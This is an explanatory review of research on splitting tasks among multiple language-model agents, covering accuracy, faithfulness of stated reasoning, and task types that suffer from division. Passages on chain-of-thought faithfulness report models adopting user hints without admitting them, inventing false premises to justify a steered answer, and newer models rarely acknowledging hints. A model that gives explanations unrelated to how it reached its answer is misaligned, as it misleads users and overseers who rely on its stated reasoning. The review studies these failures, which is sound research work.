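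Anchan and Sen attribute the gain to shorter contexts, since each calculator sees only one investor's figures. That is plausible if the problems were long, but Jwalapuram and colleagues give two very different lengths. They report an average prompt of about 4,300 tokens, estimated from the number of words, but mention more than 50,000 when describing the extractor. Estimating from words probably undercounts the tokens in tables full of numbers. But if the true average is near 4,300, a crowded context is unlikely to be the main reason GPT-5 got 43% of the answers wrong.

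The method made no real difference to GPT-4o, which scored 22.1% alone and 22.6% with the expert's division. GPT-4o still made retrieval and arithmetic mistakes when given short extracts. A clean context removes only the errors that a long context causes, so it doesn't help a model that fails even with very little to read.

The automatic frameworks did poorly for a different reason. Many of them hardly divided the work. Half of the 14 final designs that AFlow produced across several tests just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. DyLAN gives its agents different roles and lets them discuss, but with GPT-5 the agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. These frameworks are mostly compute-heavy forms of voting, so their scores are weak evidence about the effects of dividing a task.

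The frameworks did no better on BrowseComp-Plus, a test that more closely resembles research, where a system has to answer difficult questions from a fixed collection of documents. Five votes from GPT-5 scored 83.9%, while the frameworks scored between 67.6% and 81.6%. The researchers did not build an expert's division for this test. It would have been much harder to design than the one for the share-price problems, where the expert knew in advance exactly which dates and prices each calculator would need.

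## Does answering sub-questions separately make stated reasoning more faithful?

A fresh agent has less to read and hasn't seen any hints in the request about the expected answer. If a client remarks that the blood-pressure drug is probably safe for the liver, a single agent has that remark in its context throughout the task. A worker told only to count the patients with liver damage never sees the remark, so it can't influence the count. Separate contexts might therefore make reasoning more faithful, meaning that the explanation a system gives is what produced its answer. A 2023 experiment found that they do, though the answers were somewhat less accurate.

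### Deciding first and explaining later

A model that sees a whole question may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested for this in five small models that answered questions with two options, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They used a simple classifier to predict each model's final answer from its internal activity just before it began to reason. They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was above 0.9 in 14 of 15 tests on three of the four kinds of question, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on the fourth, logical deduction. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which suggests that the models were partly working out the answer as they wrote.

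The researchers then pushed each model towards the opposite answer by altering its internal activity. When the answer changed, the models sometimes invented a false premise to support it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other times they gave true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. A reader would wrongly assume that the mistake about Messi had led to the wrong answer.

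Answering sub-questions in separate contexts should make it harder for a model to adjust its reasoning to suit a conclusion. Suppose the question is whether The Shins formed before Paramore. A model that receives only "When was the band The Shins formed?" can't adjust the date to favor either answer, because the comparison isn't in its context.

### The 2023 experiment

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model reasons freely and then answers. In decomposition within one context, it writes sub-questions and answers them while seeing the whole question. In decomposition with separate contexts, it writes the sub-questions, and fresh copies of the model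 answer them without seeing the original question. The model then uses the original question and the list of sub-answers to choose a final answer. This last method resembles an orchestrator with workers.

To test whether the answer depended on the reasoning, the researchers cut the reasoning short at different points and checked whether the model already gave the same answer as it did with the full reasoning. They also put a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and checked whether its answer changed. In another test, the question included a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer. They never saw the model mention this remark in its reasoning, so when it adopted the suggestion, its explanation was unfaithful.

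| Measure | Step by step | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Dependence on the full reasoning (higher means more) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |

Answering sub-questions in separate contexts did best on all three tests of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Writing sub-questions within one context gave no protection against the wrong suggestion, so the protection seems to come from the separation. The protection was only partial because the model still saw the suggestion when it wrote the sub-questions and when it chose the final answer. Another source of bias, a set of examples whose correct answer was always A, made little difference with any of the three methods.

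The cost in accuracy depends on how often users make wrong suggestions. If a share *q* of questions includes one and the rest include no suggestion, the accuracies are

step by step: 86.0 − 21.3*q*

separate contexts: 81.8 − 9.2*q*

These are equal when *q* is about 35%. Below that, a designer who cares only about right answers should keep everything in one context. Correct suggestions would probably raise the threshold, since a model that follows suggestions benefits from them.

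The planted-mistake test is harder to interpret. If a model's answer changes, the model is relying on its stated reasoning but also passing on an error. The agents that trusted altered reports in Yang, Song and colleagues' experiment would count as highly faithful on this test. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its reasoning, or it may have openly corrected the mistake.

The result also depends on how hard the task is. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into the reasoning of a model with 9 billion parameters and had it continue. The model reached a wrong answer after 3.9% of the numerical errors in school mathematics, 22.3% of the errors in general-knowledge questions and 40.9% of those in harder reasoning problems. Similar numerical errors led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic. The model relied more on its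 written reasoning when questions were harder. It mostly ignored that reasoning on easy questions, so the reasoning revealed little about its answers.

### Reasoning models since 2023

Models that reason at length before answering disclose what influenced them more often, but not reliably. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models hints such as a user's opinion or an answer key. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the thinking texts that precede the answers mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers themselves. If a worker sends an orchestrator only its answer, the orchestrator will miss most of these acknowledgements.

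More recent models still sometimes follow wrong hints. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post about work done with an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports this for all thirty models it covers, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 models rarely admitted it. The model judging the transcripts could read only summaries of the newest models' reasoning, which may have left out some admissions. The results also depended on the judge, since an older Claude model found much less faithfulness than a newer one in the same transcripts.

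Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the explanations flagged as unfaithful for omitting a hint were faithful according to other tests. *RFEval* (2026) found that reasoning became less faithful when developers added reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

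These studies examined reasoning within a single context. The closest recent test of separation is in Christian and Mazor's *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked two models to make 65 kinds of decision about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. The table shows how far those details moved the model's answer on average, in log-odds. Zero would mean that the model answered as if it had never seen them.

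| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The details, with no special instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| A version without them, later in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

The instructions reduced some of the systematic favouritism between groups but moved the answers further from what the model would have decided without the details. Using a fresh copy that never receives the details rules out their influence, which an instruction can't do.

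The models could also call a fresh copy of themselves, but they didn't always brief it well. Sometimes they sent the facts of the case without the question, as if the copy could see the conversation. Between 10% and 16% of Qwen's briefs explicitly mentioned the person's gender, which defeated their purpose. An orchestrator could make either mistake. For example, if it asks a worker to "confirm that the drug doesn't harm the liver", it passes on the client's view along with the task.

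### One question answered in two ways

Even a faithful explanation can be false. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro is asked when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born. The model has to identify the artist and then find the date.

| Step | Direct answer | Answer through sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
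| Who did the cover art? | Not stated | Keith Parkinson (wrong; it was Larry Elmore) |
| When was the artist born? | 5 August 1948 (right) | 22 October 1958 (wrong) |

The second answer follows from the steps shown, and a reader can find the error by looking up the cover credit. The direct answer is right but comes with no steps to check. *The Savage Frontier* is only one case, but *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found no consistent link, across models and question sets, between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct.

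Madhwal and colleagues tested nine models on 1,433 multi-step questions from six benchmarks. The models answered each question from memory, first directly, then with all the sub-questions in one call, and then with a separate call for each sub-question. People checked every set of sub-questions, so a badly divided question could not explain the results.

Decomposition helped weaker models but not the strongest ones. Averaged over the six benchmarks, Llama 3.3 70B improved from 40% to about 52% with either form of decomposition. GPT-5.1 scored 72.6% when answering directly, 72.9% with the sub-questions in one call, and 69.0% with separate calls. The 3.7-point loss from separate calls is close to the 4.2-point loss in the 2023 experiment, although the models and questions were different.

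### Disagreement as a warning

The direct and decomposed answers often differed, which was useful for spotting guesses. When a model has learned a fact, its answer tends to stay the same however the question is asked, while a guess is more likely to change. Madhwal and colleagues therefore had the system reply "I don't know" whenever the two answers disagreed. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1 on four of the benchmarks, with the sub-questions in one call. Coverage is the share of questions that the system still answers. Precision is the share of its abstentions where the direct answer was wrong, and recall is the share of wrong direct answers that it withholds.

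| Benchmark | Wrong with no abstention | Coverage | Precision | Recall | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 15% | 88.6% | 86% | 63% | 6% |
| Mintaka | 14% | 93.6% | 68% | 32% | 10% |
| FRAMES | 28% | 79.3% | 66% | 52% | about 17% |
| MuSiQue | 46% | 64.9% | 75% | 59% | about 30% |

On Bamboogle, GPT-5.1 answered 104 questions correctly and 19 wrongly. The rule withheld 12 of the wrong answers and 2 of the correct ones. It withheld more correct answers on the other benchmarks, as it would have withheld Larry Elmore's birth date.

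Precision means little without the original error rate, because a system that abstained at random would have a precision equal to that rate. GPT-5.1's precision is well above its error rate on every benchmark in the table. With separate calls, Qwen3-8B's precision on FRAMES was 94%, just six points above the 88% of its direct answers that were wrong. It also answered only 10% of the questions.

Abstaining when the direct and decomposed answers disagree makes the output more truthful by removing some false answers. It adds no knowledge, so the number of correct answers can only stay the same or fall. Using the decomposed answer instead wouldn't help. When GPT-5.1's two answers disagreed, both were wrong in 67.1% of cases, only the direct one was wrong in 15.3%, and only the decomposed one was wrong in 17.6%. Abstaining on disagreement also misses errors when both methods give the same wrong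 answer. On the CRAG benchmark, asking GPT-5.1 whether it was sure of its answer detected errors better than this rule did.

Decomposition may not be the best way to produce the disagreement either. The researchers also had each of four models answer the same question seven times and treated low agreement among its answers as the warning. Decomposition was better at separating right answers from wrong ones for three of the models, but repetition was slightly better for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four. Both methods used about six times as many tokens as a single direct answer.

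### From prompts to agents with tools

Disagreement between the two methods is probably a less useful warning for agents that can search. Madhwal and colleagues' models gave conflicting answers mainly because they were guessing at facts they lacked. An agent can look those facts up, but if its search leads to a misleading page, both methods may rely on it and give the same wrong answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) studied abstention by models that were given evidence, and found that removing decomposition changed the balance between errors and coverage only moderately.

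An agent's stated reasoning can affect what it does. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers replaced the reasoning of small Qwen agents that managed files, and the agents' next actions tended to follow the replacement. But *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that agents sometimes acted even when researchers had withheld the information that should have determined their action. That study recorded what evidence an agent had, not what it relied on, and the logs of a research system have the same limitation. They can show that the orchestrator received a worker's page on liver damage, but not that the page determined the orchestrator's conclusion.

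The protection that separate contexts give should carry over better, because a worker can't be swayed by a remark it never receives, whatever tools it has. But the orchestrator isn't protected, because it has read the client's view that the drug is probably safe, and it decides which of the workers' findings to emphasise.

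## Which kinds of task suffer most from being divided?

Dividing a task seems to do the most harm when each step depends on the ones before it, and the least when several agents can work on its parts separately. Most of the evidence comes from counting completed tasks or right answers, though, which shows much less about false statements.

### Six tasks and five arrangements

The largest comparison of tasks is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which researchers at Google and MIT published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. They ran up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, as single agents and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations. Two of the teams divide the task. In one, an orchestrator directs three workers, and in the other, called the hybrid, the workers also message one another. The other two teams give every agent the whole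 task. In one, three agents debate, and in the other, three agents work independently and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.

The table shows average success rates. Error amplification, calculated here from those rates, is the failure rate with an orchestrator divided by the single agent's. A value above 1 means the divided system failed more often.

| Task | Single agent | Orchestrator and workers | Error amplification | Relative change in success, all four teams |
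|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 0.57 | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 1.00 | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 1.02 | −11% to +6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 1.03 | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 1.10 | −19% to +2% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | 28.2% | 1.66 | −70% to −39% |

The 70% drop in planning comes from the independent agents, which did not divide the task. The hybrid lost 39% and the orchestrator with workers lost 50%, which is still by far the worst result for division. On web research, the task closest to writing a report, the orchestrator made almost no difference. The figures for software repair and command-line tasks are less certain because each model attempted only 20 tasks of each kind.

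The agents' logs may help explain why planning and financial analysis differ so much. The planning tasks come from the game Minecraft, where an agent has to make an item from the materials it holds. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps. It looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The orchestrator divided the same task among three workers. The first only looked up the recipe, the second checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and the third crafted the wall. The team used much of its budget on messages.

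In the financial example, a single agent searched for news of a merger, looked briefly at the company's official filings, and then followed leads one at a time for five more turns. In the team, one worker covered news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third studied the effect on the company's operations. Each could begin without the others' findings.

The teams of agents may also have done more work than the single agent. The researchers limited the single agent to 10 steps, while an orchestrator's three workers could take up to 45 between them. They describe the budgets as matched, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, but their figures for success per thousand tokens imply that the teams used 1.3 to 4.8 times as many tokens as the single agent. Extra searching could account for part of the gain in financial analysis, since it brings in new evidence, but it can't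 explain why teams did worse in planning.

### Factual errors fell when agents checked one another

The researchers also measured factual errors. In the three arrangements where agents checked one another's work, the error rate was 22.7% lower on average than the single agent's (95% interval 20.1% to 25.3%). The largest reduction was 31.4%, in financial analysis, where many results are numbers that another agent can check. The error rate for the independent agents, which did no checking, was 4.6% higher than the single agent's.

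The same three arrangements completed about as many tasks overall as the single agent did, so a higher success rate doesn't seem to explain why they made fewer factual errors. However, the paper doesn't report how many statements each system made, so the teams may have made fewer errors partly by making fewer statements.

The researchers sorted errors into four kinds:

| Kind of error | Single agent | Independent agents | Debate | Orchestrator and workers | Hybrid |
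|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | – |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Omission | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | – |
| Coordination failure | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Numerical drift means that rounding or unit mistakes push a result more than 5% from the true value. A coordination failure is a misread message or a conflict over who does what. Letting the workers message one another seems to have made both worse.

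Omissions can fall even when handoffs lose information. The paper counts an omission when an agent fails to use an established fact that the next step needs, not when a finding is missing from the final report. An agent with less to read may be less likely to forget such a fact. The paper's figure of 66.8% for the fall is also the most favorable one, because it compares the orchestrator's rate with the top of the single agent's range. Comparing it with the bottom gives a fall of 47%.

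### The figure of 17.2

The study's most repeated finding is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for an orchestrator with workers. This does not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many errors. The single agents failed 53.4% of their tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often.

The figure is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. Even on that definition it is hard to interpret, because independent agents never coordinate and the same paper reports their rate of coordination failures as zero. The researchers also used one value per arrangement for all six benchmarks, so the figure can't show which tasks suffer most.

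The average success rates give a much less dramatic picture:

| Arrangement | Tasks failed | Failures relative to the single agent | Amplification estimated from tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Debate | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the ratio of failures, but only the independent agents fall within it. These averages seem to cover only four of the six benchmarks, since the single agent's success rates on the four with the most tasks average exactly 46.6%. Averaging the orchestrator's six ratios from the earlier table gives 1.06, still below that range. Neither average shows the difference that matters to a designer, between 0.57 for financial analysis and 1.66 for planning.

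### Does the single agent's success rate predict the effect?

The researchers fitted a formula with 20 coefficients to predict success from the model's ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. On results not used to fit it, the formula explained 37% of the variation, or 41% with a measure of ability taken from the benchmarks. A formula with only ability, tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the other terms added very little.

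Their main conclusion is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding because the coefficient for the single agent's success rate remains significant after correcting for the small number of benchmarks (*p* = 0.004) and, separately, for testing 19 coefficients at once (*p* = 0.018).

But that coefficient only shows that teams, too, do better on tasks that are easy for one agent. The claim about extra agents depends on a different coefficient, which measures whether the benefit of adding agents shrinks as the single agent's success rate rises, and it fails both corrections (*p* = 0.105 and *p* = 0.084). Only three other results pass either correction: success is higher with more tools, this benefit is smaller for more efficient arrangements, and the interaction between the token-based amplification figure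 and the single agent's success rate is negative. The smaller benefit for efficient arrangements is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that tasks with many tools favour them.

The researchers also report that the 45% rule held in 94% of 16 cases from software repair and command-line tasks. The published scores give the same figure if only the best of the four teams is counted in each case. Each score is based on only 20 tasks, so the best of four teams will often beat a low single-agent score by luck. For the orchestrator with workers, the rule held in 12 cases and failed in two, and the other two were ties.

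Six benchmarks are also too few to separate one explanation from another. Planning has steps that depend on one another and a high single-agent success rate, and either could explain why teams did badly at it. The researchers' complexity score doesn't help, because it is almost the same for financial analysis (0.407) and planning (0.419). It also depends partly on how badly teams did, so it can't independently predict their results.

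The strongest models used to derive the formula were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now several releases old. The researchers later tested GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models on web research, where an orchestrator with workers beat the single agent by 3, 8 and 14 percentage points. The formula had predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three models, but the hybrid was not the best for any of them.

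### Cutting a long text into chunks

Financial analysis and planning differ in too many ways to show what makes a task divisible. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, isolated one kind of division. They cut a long text into chunks, gave each worker one chunk, and had a manager agent combine the workers' outputs. They express the system's score, as a share of a perfect score, as a product of three fractions:

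share achieved = *D* × *C* × *W*

*D* is the highest share anyone could reach from perfect worker outputs. It is low when the parts depend on one another, because even a perfect account of each chunk leaves out the connections between them. *C* is how much of *D* the real manager achieves with perfect outputs, so it falls when the manager combines them badly. *W* is how much of that result remains when the real workers' outputs replace the perfect ones. Short chunks confuse workers less often, so *W* usually rises as the chunks get smaller.

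If *D* is 0.95 and the other two factors are 0.9 each, the system achieves 77% of a perfect score. If *D* is 0.4, the system can't exceed 40%, however good the agents are. The equation is true by definition, so no experiment can confirm it, and nobody can observe perfect outputs directly. It is still useful for asking where dividing a task loses the most.

The researchers tested six tasks on texts of 128,000 tokens, which they split into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table compares the results for the best chunk size with those of a single model given the whole text.

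| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole text | GPT-4o mini, divided | Llama 3.1 70B, whole text | Llama 3.1 70B, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a stored value | 60% | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| Find, say, the second-smallest number | 11% | 55% | 9% | 57% |
| Answer open questions | 23% | 42% | 56% | 63% |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 31% | 48% | 23% | 46% |
| Summarise a book | 13% | 15% | 19% | 28% |
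| Name a hidden speaker in a script | 19% | 18% | 18% | 17% |

Scores for open questions and summaries measure word overlap with a reference text, and all other scores are accuracies. Choosing the best of seven chunk sizes slightly overstates the divided system's performance, but not enough to explain the largest gains.

Identifying the hidden speaker was the only task that gained nothing from division. To identify a character, a model has to connect how people talk to and about that character across the script. Llama named the right speaker 17% of the time with chunks of 64,000 tokens, but only 4% with chunks of 1,000. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens did not help at either chunk size the researchers tried, so the model was not just missing connections at the boundaries between chunks.

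The number task shows how poor instructions can spoil the combined answer. Suppose the two smallest numbers in a list are in different chunks. If the orchestrator passes on the client's question unchanged, each worker returns the second-smallest number in its own chunk, and the right answer may never reach the manager. The researchers had another agent rewrite the instructions, and it asked each worker for the two smallest numbers in its chunk. Combining is a weak point in research systems too, since the agents that Hirsch and colleagues studied made more mistakes when drawing on several sources than when summarising one page.

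Xu and colleagues argue that a single model must eventually do worse than a divided system, because its loss grows faster than the length of the text, while the divided system's loss grows in proportion to it. Llama's accuracy on lookups fits this, falling from 91% at 64,000 tokens to 15% at 128,000. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, does not fit. Its lookups were perfect at every length, and its accuracy on the number task fell from 54% to 33% when the length doubled, a 1.8-fold rise in log-loss, which is less than proportional. Teams of the two weaker models still scored well above 33%. All these models date from 2024, so current ones probably need much longer texts before division helps.

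### When each agent holds only some of the facts

Naming a hidden speaker is hard because the clues are far apart. The same problem arises when different agents hold the clues. In the group tasks of *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, groups did far worse than a single agent with all the facts.

In one task, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people: a hill, a town beyond a tunnel, or a city across a bridge. Everyone knows that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill, which makes it look like a poor choice. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The group can rule out the bridge and the tunnel only by putting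 these facts together.

The agents could usually combine the facts once someone had stated them. The researchers tried several remedies with GPT-4.1 on 18 of the tasks:

| What the agents did | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% |
| Discussion with an agent that summarised each round | 24.1% |
| Two rounds of sharing facts and questioning the leading option, then a decision | 80.0% |
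| Everyone disclosed everything first | 92.6% |

A summariser helped only a little, because it could not include information that no agent had mentioned. Larger groups also did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points with three agents but by less than one point with seven.

These tasks exaggerate the problem. The researchers generated most of them with GPT-4.1 and kept only those where the model usually succeeded with all the facts and usually failed with only some. The tasks are also designed so that the facts everyone shares point to a wrong answer, which is probably uncommon in ordinary research. On three of the tasks, human groups also struggled, answering correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact from the start.

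Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, found the same weakness in newer models. When agents took turns speaking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the right decision 43.1% of the time, compared with 95.4% when every agent had all the facts. The researchers then added a controller that chose who spoke next and whether to ask for new evidence, a clarification or a challenge. When the controller used simple rules to make these choices, DeepSeek was right every time. Averaged over 12 models, accuracy was 27% with turn-taking, 70% with all the facts and no discussion, and 83% with the rule-based controller.

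The controller scored higher than full information, but the comparison is not matched. The controller's system uses many more model calls because it tries out possible next messages before committing to one. The scores also probably come from different selections of tasks, since the controller's are all multiples of 1/45, while the others fit three runs of all 65 tasks. Still, the controller's gain over turn-taking is large enough to suggest that groups fail mainly because nobody asks for the missing fact.

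Exchanging the facts is not always enough. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split data among 2 to 100 agents and gave them 30 computing problems. Some problems need only a total or a maximum, so each agent can contribute one number. Others, such as sorting a list, may need information from every agent at every point. The table shows success rates for GPT-OSS-120B. The amount of data grows with the number of agents, and the single agent receives all of it.

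| Agents sharing the data | Totals and maximums: single agent | Totals and maximums: divided | Sorting and similar: single agent | Sorting and similar: divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

Dividing a task reduced success more when its parts depended on one another. Using two agents instead of one lowered success by 15% on totals and maximums, and by 49% on sorting and similar problems. The single agent did badly with the largest amounts of data, but the divided system never overtook it, as one had on Anchan and Sen's longer ledgers. Those ledgers came with a plan for what each note had to contain. Here the agents had to organise themselves, and each had to produce the complete answer, which is harder than delivering one report through an orchestrator.

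The failures included confident false answers. In 37.2% of the runs that the researchers classified, some agents answered before they had enough information. One agent had contacted only 28 of the 100 agents and answered 208 instead of 114. In 28.6%, agents had received all the data but miscalculated the result. An orchestrator could make the first mistake by writing its report before every worker has replied, and readers would see no sign that anything was missing.

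### Which features of a task matter?

The table lists these results alongside the relevant experiments from earlier sections. Only the rows for length and checkability include direct evidence about false statements.

| Feature | Division tends to do worse when | Main evidence | What the evidence measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence between steps | Each step needs most of what earlier steps produced | Minecraft planning, hidden speakers, sorting | Completed tasks and right answers only |
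| Overlap of evidence | Agents hold different facts that matter only in combination, and nobody asks for them | Group decisions with distributed facts | Right decisions only, though omissions caused many of the failures |
| Length | All the material fits easily into one context | Chunked texts, Anchan and Sen's ledgers | Right answers, and false balances in the ledgers |
| Checkability of partial results | The next agent has nothing to check a worker's result against | Fewer factual errors in financial analysis, Singh and Pawar's early checks | Truthfulness, but in only a few settings |
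| Single-agent success | One agent already succeeds on about half of the tasks or more | The 45% rule | Completed tasks only, and the evidence is weak |

Some stages of a task can be easier to divide than others. In the drug report, a worker can count the patients with liver damage in the third document without knowing what the other nine contain, and another agent can check the count against the document. Deciding whether the drug caused the damage is harder to divide, because the answer may depend on the statin mentioned in one document, the dose in another and the patients' earlier liver tests in yet another.

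## How should a designer decide whether to divide a task?

A designer should decide separately for each stage of a task, because division can help with one stage and harm the next. The decision depends on how many errors a single agent makes because its context is crowded, and how many errors a handoff adds. Both numbers vary between systems, so the designer has to measure them.

### What builders recommend

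In 2025 Anthropic described its multi-agent research system, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against multi-agent designs. Their later statements differ less. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan, compares splitting a coding task among agents to a game of telephone and concludes that a single agent with well-managed context can often do better.

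Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) accepts part of this argument. It warns that critical details often disappear after several handoffs through an orchestrator, and advises teams to start with the simplest pattern that could work. For teams that have already decided to use several agents, it usually recommends an orchestrator with sub-agents, as long as the subtasks depend little on one another. For research in which one agent's findings should redirect another's search, it suggests a shared store that every agent can read.

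Much of the remaining disagreement comes from people having different tasks in mind. Yan was talking about writing code, where the parts have to fit together. In Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, the main agent writes the code and sends out sub-agents to search or look into independent questions. This is close to what Cognition recommends, and most logged coding sessions used no sub-agents.

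Neither publication gives data, so both are best read as reports of experience from companies that sell agents. The most useful advice is Anthropic's suggestion to divide work by the context each agent needs, not by the type of work it does.

### Measure the single agent first

Suppose the safety review of the blood-pressure drug now has to cover 40 documents, which together just fit into one agent's context. The review will make about 240 claims. Of these, 200 are findings that each come from a single document, such as a count of patients, and 40 are conclusions that draw on several documents. The error rates in this example are invented.

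The designer starts with ten pilot runs of a single agent, which notes each document's findings as it reads. The designer shuffles the documents between runs, because otherwise the last ten documents might be the hardest. For each run, the designer counts the agent's claims, its false claims, and the findings it missed from a list that an expert prepared in advance.

The designer should first test an automatic checker against human labels, as in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026). The designer can then set the checker's threshold so that it flags a chosen share, say 90%, of the citations that people marked as unsupported. The checker will flag the same share in new reports only if they resemble the labelled ones, so the labelled sample should include reports from both the single agent and the divided system.

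In the pilot, the single agent gets 3% of findings wrong in the first ten documents, 5% in the next ten, then 9% and 15% in the last two sets of ten. That makes 16 false findings out of 200. It also gets 8 of the 40 conclusions wrong, so 10% of its claims are false overall. If the error rate for findings had stayed at 3%, there would have been little reason to divide the reading.

### Mark which parts depend on each other

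Next, the designer lists the questions the review has to answer and notes which documents each one requires. Counting the patients with liver damage in a trial requires one document. Working out whether the regulator's review describes the same patients as a trial paper requires both documents. Deciding whether the drug caused the damage may require most of the 40 documents.

This list shows the designer where to divide the task. If four workers read ten documents each, the trial paper and the regulator's review of that trial should go to the same worker, who can then notice that both report the same 4 cases. The list also shows what each worker should be asked to report. A rare rash looks unimportant in any single document, so each worker's brief should request every adverse event, however minor it seems.

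### Estimate the cost of a handoff

To measure how a handoff affects the number of false claims, the designer saves the single agent's state after it has read all 40 documents but before it writes its conclusions. Some runs continue from that state, while others start a fresh agent that has only the pages of findings. The difference in false claims between the two sets of runs is the handoff's net effect, which includes any benefit from the fresh agent's shorter context.

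The fresh agent should use the same model, because switching models has its own drawbacks. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) describes runs that start with a cheaper model and switch to a more expensive one. In one model family, these runs recovered 39% to 57% of the quality gap between the two models but cost more than using the expensive model throughout.

A designer could find out what a page of findings has lost by adapting a test from Liu's experiment. The test had a multiple-choice question for each rule of a game, and each question included the option "the note does not say". A model that could see only the note answered the questions, and its answers showed whether the note had each rule right, had it wrong or left it out. The designer could write similar questions about the 40 documents.

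Even a complete page can fail. Several of the notes that Liu wrote as a model answer stated every rule, but agents couldn't use them until he reworded them. The questions can therefore help explain a loss, but the restarted runs are needed to test for one.

Suppose the agents that continue get 20% of conclusions wrong, while the restarted agents get 30% wrong and also misstate 2% of the single-document findings that their pages had right.

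### Divide only where it removes more errors than it adds

A worker with ten documents should do about as well as the single agent did on its first ten, so 3% of its findings will be wrong. The handoff then introduces errors into 2% of the correct ones, which brings the total to 4.9%.

| Documents already in the single agent's context | Single agent's false findings | Divided system's false findings | Change per 50 findings |
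|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 3% | 4.9% | +1.0 |
| 10–19 | 5% | 4.9% | 0.0 |
| 20–29 | 9% | 4.9% | −2.0 |
| 30–39 | 15% | 4.9% | −5.0 |

The single agent would be the better choice for 20 documents, because it would get only 4% of findings wrong. With 40 documents, dividing the reading removes about six false findings.

Dividing everything would lose most of that gain. If the orchestrator writes its 40 conclusions from the workers' pages alone, 12 will be false instead of 8.

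| Plan | False findings (of 200) | False conclusions (of 40) | False share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 16 | 8 | 10.0% |
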